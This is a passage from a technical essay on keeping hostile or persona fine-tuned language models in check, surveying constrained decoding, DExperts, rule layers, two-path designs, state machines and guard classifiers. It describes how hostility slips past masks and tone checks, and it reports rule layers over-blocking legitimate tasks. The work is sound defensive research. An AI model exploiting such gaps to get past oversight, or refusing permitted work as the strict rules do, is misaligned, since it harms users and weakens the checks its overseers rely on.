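A reply can also stop before it is complete. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that, even with the mask on, only 88.4% of one small Qwen model's JSON answers to school maths questions were readable, probably because some reached the length limit before the closing bracket. The server should discard such fragments without showing them to anyone.

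### What each kind of field can carry

How much hostility a constraint shuts out depends on what the schema leaves open.

| Kind of field | Example | What hostility can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed choice | refund, reject or escalate | make a spiteful choice |
| Number | credibility of the complaint, from 0 to 10 | give an unfairly low score |
| Fixed pattern | date of the next reply | pick the latest date permitted |
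| Free text | message to the customer | say anything |

The first three kinds leave no room for tone, but schemas often include a free-text field for a comment or a reason, and a single such field can carry any tone. A grammar for valid HTML would likewise permit any insult between two tags. Khan and Qin found less anger in HTML than in other formats, but they did not use a mask.

In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) tested closed fields on requests that language models wrote to online services such as Slack and Google Calendar. They constrained the output to match each service's official specification. This eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments, and when the models had to write the whole request, the share of correct requests roughly tripled on average. A legal request can still be wrong, for example if it deletes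 the wrong calendar entry.

A leak rate based on tone would miss this kind of error. A judge model would presumably give the label "reject" a zero for anger, even if the hostile model rejected twice as many complaints as the base model. The studio should therefore send the same thousand complaints to both models under the same schema and compare how often each label appears.

It isn't clear how large the difference would be. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained a model to express an emotion, it showed the emotion more often in open answers than when it chose from a list. Closed choices may therefore bring out less of a trait, although naming one's own emotion is a different task from judging a complaint.

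*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) examines whether the wording of field names works as a hidden instruction. If it does, a field called "reason_for_rejection" could make any model reject more often, perhaps with a larger effect on a hostile one.

To remove tone entirely, the studio could have its staff write the replies and let the model choose among them, with ordinary code filling in the name and order number. This would work well for questions about deliveries but badly for anything the staff hadn't foreseen.

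### Why word lists miss tone

If the studio needs free text, it might leave the field open and mask only a list of offensive words. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) makes the familiar objection that such lists block harmless text, since a ban on "kill" also rules out a sentence about killing cancer cells. It also objects that small spelling changes get around them.

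A third objection is that masking a word shifts its probability to the model's other choices, and a hostile model's second choice is usually hostile too. Suppose the reply so far is "You are an", and the hostile model gives "idiot" 50%, "imbecile" 30%, "annoyance" 15% and "important" 5%. Banning "idiot" doubles the probabilities of the other three, so "imbecile" becomes the most likely word at 60% and "important" rises to only 10%.

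A longer list of banned words would eventually catch all the insults, but a model can express contempt without them. For example, "As I have now explained twice, the form is at the top of the page" contains no word that anyone would ban.

In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four Qwen models to label film reviews as positive or negative, but blocked both words from the output. The models had to choose from ten substitutes, such as "enjoyable" and "disappointing". Accuracy fell from 82–95% to 76–86%, so the models could still express most of the judgement in other words.

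The ten substitutes all expressed approval or disapproval, which made the task easier than finding a way around a ban unaided. But a ban on a few dozen insults leaves the rest of the language available. Nguyen and colleagues present the result as promising for content filters because the model can still give its answer without the forbidden words, but for the same reason it is discouraging for someone trying to suppress an attitude.

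*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) similarly says that decoding methods in general mostly control surface properties such as syntax. It also points out that harm in conversation often builds up gradually. Ten curt replies may each be acceptable but together amount to contempt, which a grammar that checks one reply at a time cannot detect.

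### Effects on quality and speed

Researchers disagree about whether constraints make answers worse. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with and without enforced JSON. One task was to answer questions about a passage, and another was to follow checkable instructions, such as avoiding certain punctuation. Six of the models had been through instruction training, like the assistants people normally use. Their scores, in per cent, were:

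| Model | Passage questions, free text | Passage questions, JSON | Instructions, free text | Instructions, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 75.1 | 72.7 | 84.1 | 52.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.1 | 73.7 | 60.0 | 44.2 |
| Phi-3 | 72.8 | 63.2 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek | 68.2 | 56.9 | 47.4 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 67.6 | 57.2 | 39.2 | 30.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 59.4 | 50.6 | 42.7 | 28.9 |

All six did worse on both tasks. The drop in instruction-following may be partly artificial, since some rules about punctuation and layout are hard to follow inside JSON. Differences on multiple-choice tests were mostly small.

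Schall and de Melo also report that constraints often help raw networks, which have had no instruction training, but their figures support this only weakly. On the passage questions, two of the five raw networks improved and three got worse, one by 34 percentage points.

When the mask enforced JSON but the prompt didn't mention it, the raw Mistral model's score on passage questions fell from 71.5% to 4.6%. The instruction-trained version's score fell by less than three points.

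Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier studies blamed the mask for the effects of the prompt. Schall and de Melo, for instance, compared a model asked for plain text with a model asked for JSON and constrained to produce it, so both the prompt and the mask differed. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the expected format fixed and changed only whether the mask was on. Across eleven models, performance with the mask was as good or better, by up to 17.4 percentage points.

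They also give a short proof. Take the correct answer, *Y*, and suppose the constraint permits it. Masking divides its probability by the product of the *Z* values along the way. None of these exceeds one, so

*P*′(*Y*) = *P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ) ≥ *P*(*Y*).

If the model's reasoning before the answer stays the same, the correct answer can only become more likely. But the same proof applies to any permitted answer *Y*, including a spiteful one, so the result gives no reason to worry less about a hostile model's choices.

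Some of the measured gains also come from strict scoring. One Gemma model scored 0% on school maths without the mask and 86.7% with it, because almost none of its unmasked answers exactly matched the required format. Constraints that also used knowledge of the task produced more interesting gains. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, permitting only four-letter answers raised Llama 3 8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing the JSON format alone had no effect.

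The studies give little reason to worry about the mask itself, as long as the prompt describes the format and the schema permits every answer that could be right. But it is easy to write a schema that excludes a correct answer. *Language Models Need Some Space*, which concerns program code, reports that overly strict constraints can make a model much worse at doing what a person wants.

Reasoning inside a rigid format still seems to lower accuracy, in Nguyen and colleagues' data as in the earlier studies. On the task with four names, Llama 3 8B got only 2% right when it had to put its reasoning in a JSON field. It reached the 71% when it reasoned freely first and only its final answer was constrained. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* likewise recommends letting the model write an unrestricted draft and then convert it into the required format.

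A hostile model can write anything in that draft, just as it could in a free-text field. The server would have to delete the draft before anything reached the customer or the conversation history. Even then, three sentences of sneering at the complaint are likely to influence the label the model generates next.

The effect on speed depends mainly on the software. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) tested small models and found that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a plain prompt on school maths, but on a harder set it was faster. Geng and colleagues measured 15.4 milliseconds per token for an unconstrained Llama model on one group of schemas. The time rose to 30.3 milliseconds with a system called Outlines and fell to 6.4 with one called Guidance. Guidance saves time by inserting text without running the model wherever the grammar allows only one continuation.

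### When nothing on the list fits

A closed list can lead a model to choose an unsuitable option. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, tested four small models on a benchmark for picking a software tool for each user request. For some requests, no available tool is suitable and the right answer is "None". The study compared free answers with answers restricted by masking to a list of every tool name and "None". The table gives the share of requests with no suitable tool that each model answered correctly.

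| Model | Free answer | Closed list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 66.2% |

Lee and colleagues suspect that the closed list biases the smallest Qwen model towards naming a tool. The model's other scores fit this explanation. When it had to tell similar tools apart, the list raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 65.9%, so naming a tool more often could have helped there and hurt where no tool was suitable. The list had the opposite effect on the two Llama models, so a studio can't predict the effect on its own model without testing.

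An output format that leaves no room for refusal can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The help desk's schema should therefore include a label for complaints that fit none of the other labels, and the studio should test that the model uses it for such complaints. A human could then handle them.

### Soft constraints

A hard constraint can't judge the tone of free text, but the software can make hostile words less likely without forbidding them. The best-known method is DExperts, which Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses two helper models alongside the main one. The expert has learned from non-toxic text and the anti-expert from toxic text. At each step, the software computes a score for every token,

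log *P*₀ + α × (log *P*₊ − log *P*₋),

and turns the scores back into probabilities that add up to one. *P*₀ is the main model's probability for the token, *P*₊ the expert's, *P*₋ the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength. Subtracting the anti-expert's preferences lowers the score of words that a toxic writer would favour.

In an example with invented numbers, the main model assigns an insult a probability of 80% and a neutral word 20%. The expert assigns the insult 5% and the neutral word 95%, and the anti-expert assigns each 50%.

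| Strength α | Insult | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 17.4% | 82.6% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 98.9% |

DExperts makes the insult rare but not impossible, so it gives no guarantee. However, it works on open text, which has no fixed structure for a grammar to enforce.

Surana and colleagues repeated the DExperts experiments in 2026 with the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019. They had it continue ordinary sentence openings from the web and scored the results with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Without DExperts, 4.2% of continuations scored above the toxicity threshold, and with it none did. When they switched to openings from a collection of text that expresses veiled prejudice without slurs, 1.5% of continuations scored above the threshold.

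Surana and colleagues interpret the 1.5% as a weakness against subtle hostility, which is plausible because the anti-expert learned mostly from open abuse. But they don't report how GPT-2 does on the same openings without DExperts, so the method may have removed most of the toxicity or hardly any. Perspective is also poor at detecting veiled hostility, so the true rate could be higher.

DExperts took 2.0 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 without it. Running three models of equal size should take only about three times as long as running one, so much of the delay probably came from Surana and colleagues' implementation. The time rose to 3.2 seconds on the veiled openings, but this test allowed 30 new tokens instead of 20, which would account for most of the increase. Surana and colleagues attribute it to a harder search for safe text, although DExperts does the same work for every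 token. They reduced α from 2.0 to 1.5 to make the text more natural but did not measure fluency.

If a studio uses its villain as both the main model and the anti-expert, and its polite base model as the expert, then *P*₀ and *P*₋ are the same. At α = 1 they cancel and leave only the polite base model, at twice the computation of running it alone. Values of α between 0 and 1 would give a mixture of the two models, which might suit a mildly irritable character, such as a shopkeeper.

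DExperts makes more sense when the hostile model has also learned something worth keeping. For example, a help-desk model trained on the replies of human staff may learn both good answers and rudeness. The anti-expert would then have to learn only the rudeness, or the subtraction would remove the good answers too.

Later methods take the correction from different sources. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) lists some that use guidance from the model itself and others that use a reward model to score partial replies. Its own method adjusts the numerical form of the input and leaves decoding unchanged.

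*CoGate* (2026), which steers models towards secure program code, identifies a weakness shared by the whole family. The correction depends on a ratio, which doesn't reflect how confident the helper models are. If the expert gives a word 0.2% and the anti-expert gives it 0.1%, the word gets the same boost as one to which they give 60% and 30%. In the first case both probabilities are low, and the difference between them may be noise. *CoGate* tries to fix this by taking the expert's confidence into account. Confidence could matter for tone too, because most words in a reply about a refund are neither polite nor rude, and the helpers are little use in choosing them.

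### Tests on a hostile model

There seem to be no published measurements of an angry or hostile fine-tune with and without constrained decoding. The closest experiment on hard constraints is the film-review one, but it concerns a model's opinion of a text, not its attitude to the user. The work on soft constraints used GPT-2, which picked up its toxicity from web text and was not trained to be hostile. A fine-tuned model that gives an insult a probability of 99% instead of 5% would need a much stronger correction, which is more likely to damage the text.

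The experiment would need little compute because Khan and Qin's angry model is small. A tester could ask it for a JSON reply containing a label, a score and a message to the customer. The prompt should be identical with the mask on and off, for the reason Nguyen and colleagues give, and the base model should answer the same questions for comparison. The labels and scores would show how far anger distorts decisions. The messages would show whether the mask makes the text written to the customer angrier. This could happen because the model can put angry text before or after the JSON when the mask is off, but only in the message when it is on.

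## Rules outside the model

A mask can stop a hostile model from insulting a customer in a label field, but the hostile weights still determine which label it outputs. A symbolic control layer, whose rules run outside the model, can make that decision instead. The help desk's code could look up the order, find that the parcel is ten days late and grant the refund, so that the model only writes the message.

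A rule layer can act at several points. At each one, code can guarantee one thing exactly, but something else still depends on judgement.

| What the rules do | What code can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the model sees | which text enters the prompt | the model may lack something it needed |
| Hold the conversation in stages | which stages can follow, and which adapter each one uses | a move that depends on the user's mood or meaning |
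| Choose among templates | that the user reads one of a known set of texts | the chosen text may not fit |
| Check actions | that no action breaks a written rule | the rules may not cover the harm |
| Check finished replies | that a flagged reply never reaches the user | the check may not recognise hostility |

*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) recommends that models in business software interpret text and propose actions, while ordinary code controls permissions, validation and final outcomes. The models still make mistakes, but with smaller consequences.

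### Checking actions

Actions are the easiest thing to check, because code can compare them with a company's records. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested this on language models that serve customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a programming language in which one can also prove theorems. Each action goes through four steps:

1. The model proposes an action, such as exchanging an item.
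2. Code collects the relevant facts from the company's database and the log of earlier actions.
3. The action passes if some rule permits it, it meets every requirement, and no prohibition applies. Missing data counts as a failure.
4. The software carries out the action, or refuses and tells the model which rule it broke.

The facts never come from the model's text, so the model can't get a payment approved by writing that the customer has agreed. Sankar and colleagues also proved that the program's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules.

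Five Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the checker and none with it, while the share of tasks they completed fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%. The guarantee holds only if the database is right and every action passes through the checker, and it covers only what somebody has written as a rule. A judge model that read the companies' full policies found a violation in 9.7% of conversations without the checker and 6.5% with it, though some of those verdicts may be wrong.

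Strict rules can also block most legitimate work. On a second benchmark, where attackers try to misuse the model, the rules let it read records but barred almost all changes. They cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but also cut the share of legitimate tasks the model completed from 53.1% to 12.5%.

These rules have a further gap when the model is hostile. They only forbid actions, so a model that never proposes the refund breaks none of them. The studio would need rules that start an action, such as granting any refund for a parcel more than a week late.

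Rules can catch every fault of some types and miss other types entirely. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), eight rules applied to records of agents' actions caught every fault of four types and none of two others. A rule added later caught all 50 cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that the original rules had passed.

### Separate paths for deciding and speaking

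Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Logic from Persona*, control what the model sees. Their system is a coach that runs on a laptop and gives advice in the voice of a fictional character. It uses one base model with two kinds of adapter, in four steps:

1. The logic path, with its own adapter, receives the user's current message and a few readings, such as how rested the user is. It never receives the conversation history.
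2. It returns a short record of the user's state and a recommended action. Code checks the record's format and adds points that the reply must mention.
3. The software switches to the persona adapter.
4. The persona path receives the record and the whole history, and writes the reply in character.

They compared the two-path system with a single path that did everything in one prompt, and with a variant that gave both paths the history. All three ran on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, each compressed to 4 bits per weight. In one task, a user who hasn't slept plans to drink three energy drinks before a pitch to investors. In the other, the user asks whether a crypto token creates problems under US securities law. The tests used two personas, four levels of misleading material and five random seeds, for a total of 480 runs.

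The misleading material included earlier replies in which the assistant had tolerated an energy drink. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an answer mentions the right actions. An answer without a readable record gets 0.15.

| Model | Version | Clean prompt | Misleading history | Plus a long, anxious message | Plus sample lines in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Single path | 0.669 | 0.450 | 0.219 | 0.150 |
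| Llama 8B | Two paths | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Llama 8B | Two paths, history given to both | 0.655 | 0.798 | 0.515 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 4B | Single path | 0.487 | 0.209 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Gemma 4B | Two paths | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| Gemma 4B | Two paths, history given to both | 0.695 | 0.182 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The two-path scores never change because the logic path receives the same prompt and random seed at every level, so it produces the same text. Its outputs were identical in all 40 comparisons. The design guarantees this result, so Nakatsu and Wang rightly apply no statistical test to it.

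The single path failed mostly because the models stopped following the output format. At the two worst levels, Llama produced no readable record in 80% and 95% of runs, and Gemma never produced one. The models tended to keep chatting in character instead. When Nakatsu and Wang scored everything the model wrote, with or without a record, Llama's score still fell from 0.78 to 0.38, so a mask that enforced the format would have hidden only part of the damage.

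Giving the logic path the history tests the separate adapter and the shorter format without the restriction. On Llama, they raised scores well above the single path's at every level of misleading material, although one of the three differences was no longer statistically significant under stricter keyword matching. On Gemma, they made no difference once there was any history. Only withholding the history worked on both models. However, withholding it can also lower scores, because history can be useful. Llama scored 0.798 with the misleading history and 0.655 without it, because the old replies also contained some good advice.

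Separating the paths did not help Llama in an earlier test with short, clean prompts, where there was nothing to protect against. It scored 0.583 with two paths and 0.588 with one. Gemma did gain from the separation even on clean prompts, perhaps because the persona instructions alone distracted the smaller model. The second path also takes time. On Llama, the first turn took 28.2 seconds with two paths and 18.2 seconds with one.

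The logic path appeals to the studio because the persona can't influence its decisions. In the single path, Llama's clean-prompt score was 0.72 with one persona and 0.62 with the other, while the logic path's output was the same for both. A help desk built this way could decide on refunds without using the hostile adapter or the villain's earlier lines.

The experiment is weak evidence about hostility, though. One persona, Makima, has a "cold, commanding" tone, but she orders the user to rest and drink water. Neither persona was trained to be hostile, and each persona adapter had only 20 examples. Nakatsu and Wang measured whether replies mentioned the right actions and did not measure tone, so the leak rate is unknown. It would probably be high, because the design keeps the persona from changing the decision but lets the persona path write every reply the user reads.

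The persona path also did not reliably pass on the decision. On Llama, its replies mentioned 78% of the required actions after the misleading history, but only 38% once the long message was added. Handwritten instructions can also spread to the wrong context. A line in Makima's prompt told the model to mention caffeine, a nap and cold water, and nine of the 20 replies that Llama wrote as Makima about securities law brought up one of these.

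Nakatsu and Wang both work at AO, Inc., which has not released the persona adapters or the software that coordinates the two paths. Outsiders can recompute the scores from the published logs but can't rerun the experiment. The original plan was for 30 to 50 tasks, but Nakatsu and Wang ran only two, both of which they had written themselves.

### Keeping the stage in code

A rule such as "be hostile in the scene and neutral afterwards" works only if something keeps track of which stage the conversation has reached. Models are bad at tracking this themselves. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B followed 89% of the rules in force on the first turn of a conversation and 65% on the eighth. Telling it to write down the current rules before each answer made its performance worse, and its notes matched the true list 0.3% of the time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Procedural Rules* (2025),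 which concerns trading with characters in a game, similarly found no benefit from just telling the model to name the previous stage.

A finite-state machine keeps the stage in a variable that the model can't edit. *CLARITY* (2025), a medical triage assistant, defines one formally. Its core is a transition function,

δ(*q*, *w*) = *q*′,

which takes the current state *q* and the conversation so far, *w*, and returns the next state *q*′. The definition also includes a starting state, a default state, a set of final states and a maximum number of attempts, so a conversation can't go round in circles for ever.

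The function may include a step that can go wrong. In *SHERPA* (2025), either fixed rules or a language model can choose the next move, but only from a list of permitted ones. *Structure Matters* (2026) describes a therapy chatbot with 12 states. Code makes the chatbot wait for at least two messages about the user's feelings, and this check is exact. A language model then classifies the feelings as positive or negative, and a mistake sends the user down the wrong branch.

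Games have long used finite-state machines, and *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) has a language model write one from a character's profile. The resulting characters behave more consistently than prompted ones. Such a machine could allow the studio's villain to turn furious only after the player insults the character, but the game would still need a way to recognise the insult.

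### Checking finished replies

When the model writes free text, the rule layer needs a way to classify its tone. Toolkits such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails let developers script conversation flow and attach checks to the model's inputs and outputs. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that many of these checks are themselves trained models, so the rule layer is only as reliable as those models.

In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) study exact rules that depend on uncertain facts. Two trainee clinical psychologists agreed on four rules for mental-health chatbots, one of which requires a crisis line in any reply to a user in crisis. The rules use 16 facts about the conversation, and the researchers checked the rules on all 393,216 valid combinations of those facts. Code determines one fact, whether the reply contains the US emergency numbers 988 or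 911. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplies the other 15.

Lyu and colleagues compared the rule layer with the same Llama model acting as a judge that reads the rules and gives a verdict. On the crisis rule, each method missed 2 of 13 violations. The rule layer raised a false alarm in 39 of 81 cases without a violation, and the judge in 23. But the judge's output also called for a crisis line in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one, a mistake the rule layer can't make because it uses code to check for the number.

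When Llama can't establish a fact, the rule layer treats the worst case as true. On 500 borderline prompts, chosen to provoke needless refusals, the layer blocked 6.0% of replies at first and 16.0% after a revision. Most of the increase came from rewording the questions put to Llama, and very little from the new rules. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged, and most of the others gained a line recommending professional help. If uncertain facts had triggered no rules, the layer would have blocked 24 replies instead of 80. A studio also has to decide whether its rules should apply when a reply's tone is unclear.

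Ready-made guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, also vary widely. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three of them on medical questions, and *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail on conversations, using the professional rules of several lawyers' associations.

| Guard | Material | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | medical questions | 98.6% | 7.4% |
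| ShieldGemma-2B | medical questions | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | medical questions | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| Bedrock Guardrail | conversations, three sets of legal rules | 25–32% | 0.9–4.3% |

Most of the 18 guard models in *TRACE* (2026) also leaned heavily towards either misses or false alarms. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) tested NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-4o-mini, on five sets of prompts. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into one number, ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, and each check took about a second.

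These tests concern dangerous content, and tone is probably harder. In *Bias Beneath the Tone* (2025), classifiers labelled the tone of assistants' replies with more than 96% accuracy. But high accuracy can hide missed hostility. If 96% of replies are neutral, a classifier that always answers "neutral" is 96% accurate and catches no hostility. An average that gives rare tones the same weight as common ones was only 0.66 to 0.80. Many errors involved polite wording with a negative meaning, which is how a cold help desk would sound. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) studied a chatbot on the Chinese network Weibo that users found harsh. It combined toxicity scores with a close reading of low-scoring replies to look for hostility beneath neutral wording.

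### A supervisor borrowed from robotics

Engineers don't trust a robot's learned controller unconditionally. A separate safety layer examines each planned movement and overrides it if it would lead somewhere dangerous. Ramnauth and colleagues propose the same for conversations. If *S* is the set of acceptable states, the supervisor should allow only the actions

*A*(*s*) = { *a* : *f*(*s*, *a*, ξ) is in *S* for every ξ },

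where *s* is the current state, *f* gives the next state, and ξ stands for everything the supervisor can't control, such as the user's reaction. A conversation that starts in *S*, and always has such an action available, then stays in *S*.

Engineers can often calculate *f* for a robot arm, but nobody can calculate it for an angry customer. Ramnauth and colleagues say that their system, the Grounded Observer, gives no absolute guarantee. It scores each draft before the user sees it. In their example, the user's frustration is 0.82 out of 1, which requires a reply with an empathy score of at least 0.50. With a tolerance of 0.05, the observer rejects a draft that scores 0.21, which is 0.29 too low, and asks for another. A draft that scores 0.47 passes. After too many attempts, the system can use a prepared reply. The arithmetic is exact, but the scores would have to come from classifiers.

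They also suggest, but have not built, a remedy for curtness that builds up over many turns. The supervisor would keep a running total of negative remarks and allow only gentler replies as the total approached a limit.

The same team measured an earlier version in *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), where the observer's job was to keep a model to small talk. The observer gave the model advice for later turns after 106 of 250 replies (42.4%) and forced it to rewrite 14 (5.6%). The supervised replies were shorter and more positive than those of the unsupervised system. These figures don't measure how often the observer was right to intervene.

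In another deployment, a robot helped distressed schoolchildren calm down. Its activities came from templates, so the supervisor mainly controlled timing, such as when the robot should stay silent or switch to a breathing exercise. Ramnauth and colleagues present these cases as demonstrations and don't claim they validate the approach.

### A hostile customer and a neutral debrief

Staff training, one use for a hostile persona, often includes feedback after practice. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) comes from a project in which learners practise handling returns and complaints. In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), trainee counsellors talk to a simulated patient and then study a dashboard that shows how the patient's state changed in response to what they said. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) reports a randomised study of such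 practice with more than 90 novices.

Suppose a retailer wants trainees to face a customer who is furious about a broken kettle, and then to get neutral feedback. Its server could hold each session in four stages:

| Stage | What the trainee reads | Hostile adapter | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | a fixed text | off | the trainee presses Start |
| Practice | the customer's replies | on | the trainee presses Stop, or 12 replies, or 15 minutes |
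| Debrief | a template, filled in by code | off | the trainee presses Finish |
| Closed | a fixed farewell | off | nothing |

Only the buttons and the limits move the session to its next stage, so typing "stay in character for the feedback" has no effect. If the server loses track of the stage, it should go to the debrief, so that a fault ends the hostility early. Code can't make a trainee read the debrief before closing the window, but it can show the text first at the next login.

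The debrief has to reflect what the trainee did. With the adapter off and a mask limiting its output to yes or no, the base model could read the transcript and answer three questions: did the trainee acknowledge the problem, offer a remedy and stay polite? The answers have eight possible combinations, so a trainer can write all eight debriefs in advance and know that none is hostile. The answers may be wrong, and the customer's abuse in the transcript might affect them, so the trainer should compare a sample with their own verdicts.

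A personal comment in free text would be more useful to the trainee, but it brings back the question of tone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tone check catches 80% of hostile comments and wrongly blocks 5% of the others. In 10,000 sessions:

| Who writes the comment | Hostile comments written | Hostile comments that reach trainees | Harmless comments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (0.2% hostile) | 20 | 4 | 499 |
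| Model with the hostile adapter on (40% hostile) | 4,000 | 800 | 300 |

Switching the adapter off prevents far more hostile comments here than the check does. With the base model, the check blocks about 31 harmless comments for every hostile one it catches, so the retailer might reasonably drop the check.

The practice stage also needs a check for slurs or threats that would be unacceptable from a real customer. When the check blocks a reply, the system should substitute a stock angry line, such as a demand to see the manager. A polite fallback would lower retention in the only stage where the retailer wants hostility.

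The retailer might also want to end the practice early if the trainee seems distressed. A classifier that checks for distress after each reply and has a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly cut short about 22% of full-length sessions (1 − 0.98¹²), if its errors were independent. The Stop button doesn't cause false alarms, and the limit of 12 replies still ends the scene if the classifier misses real distress.
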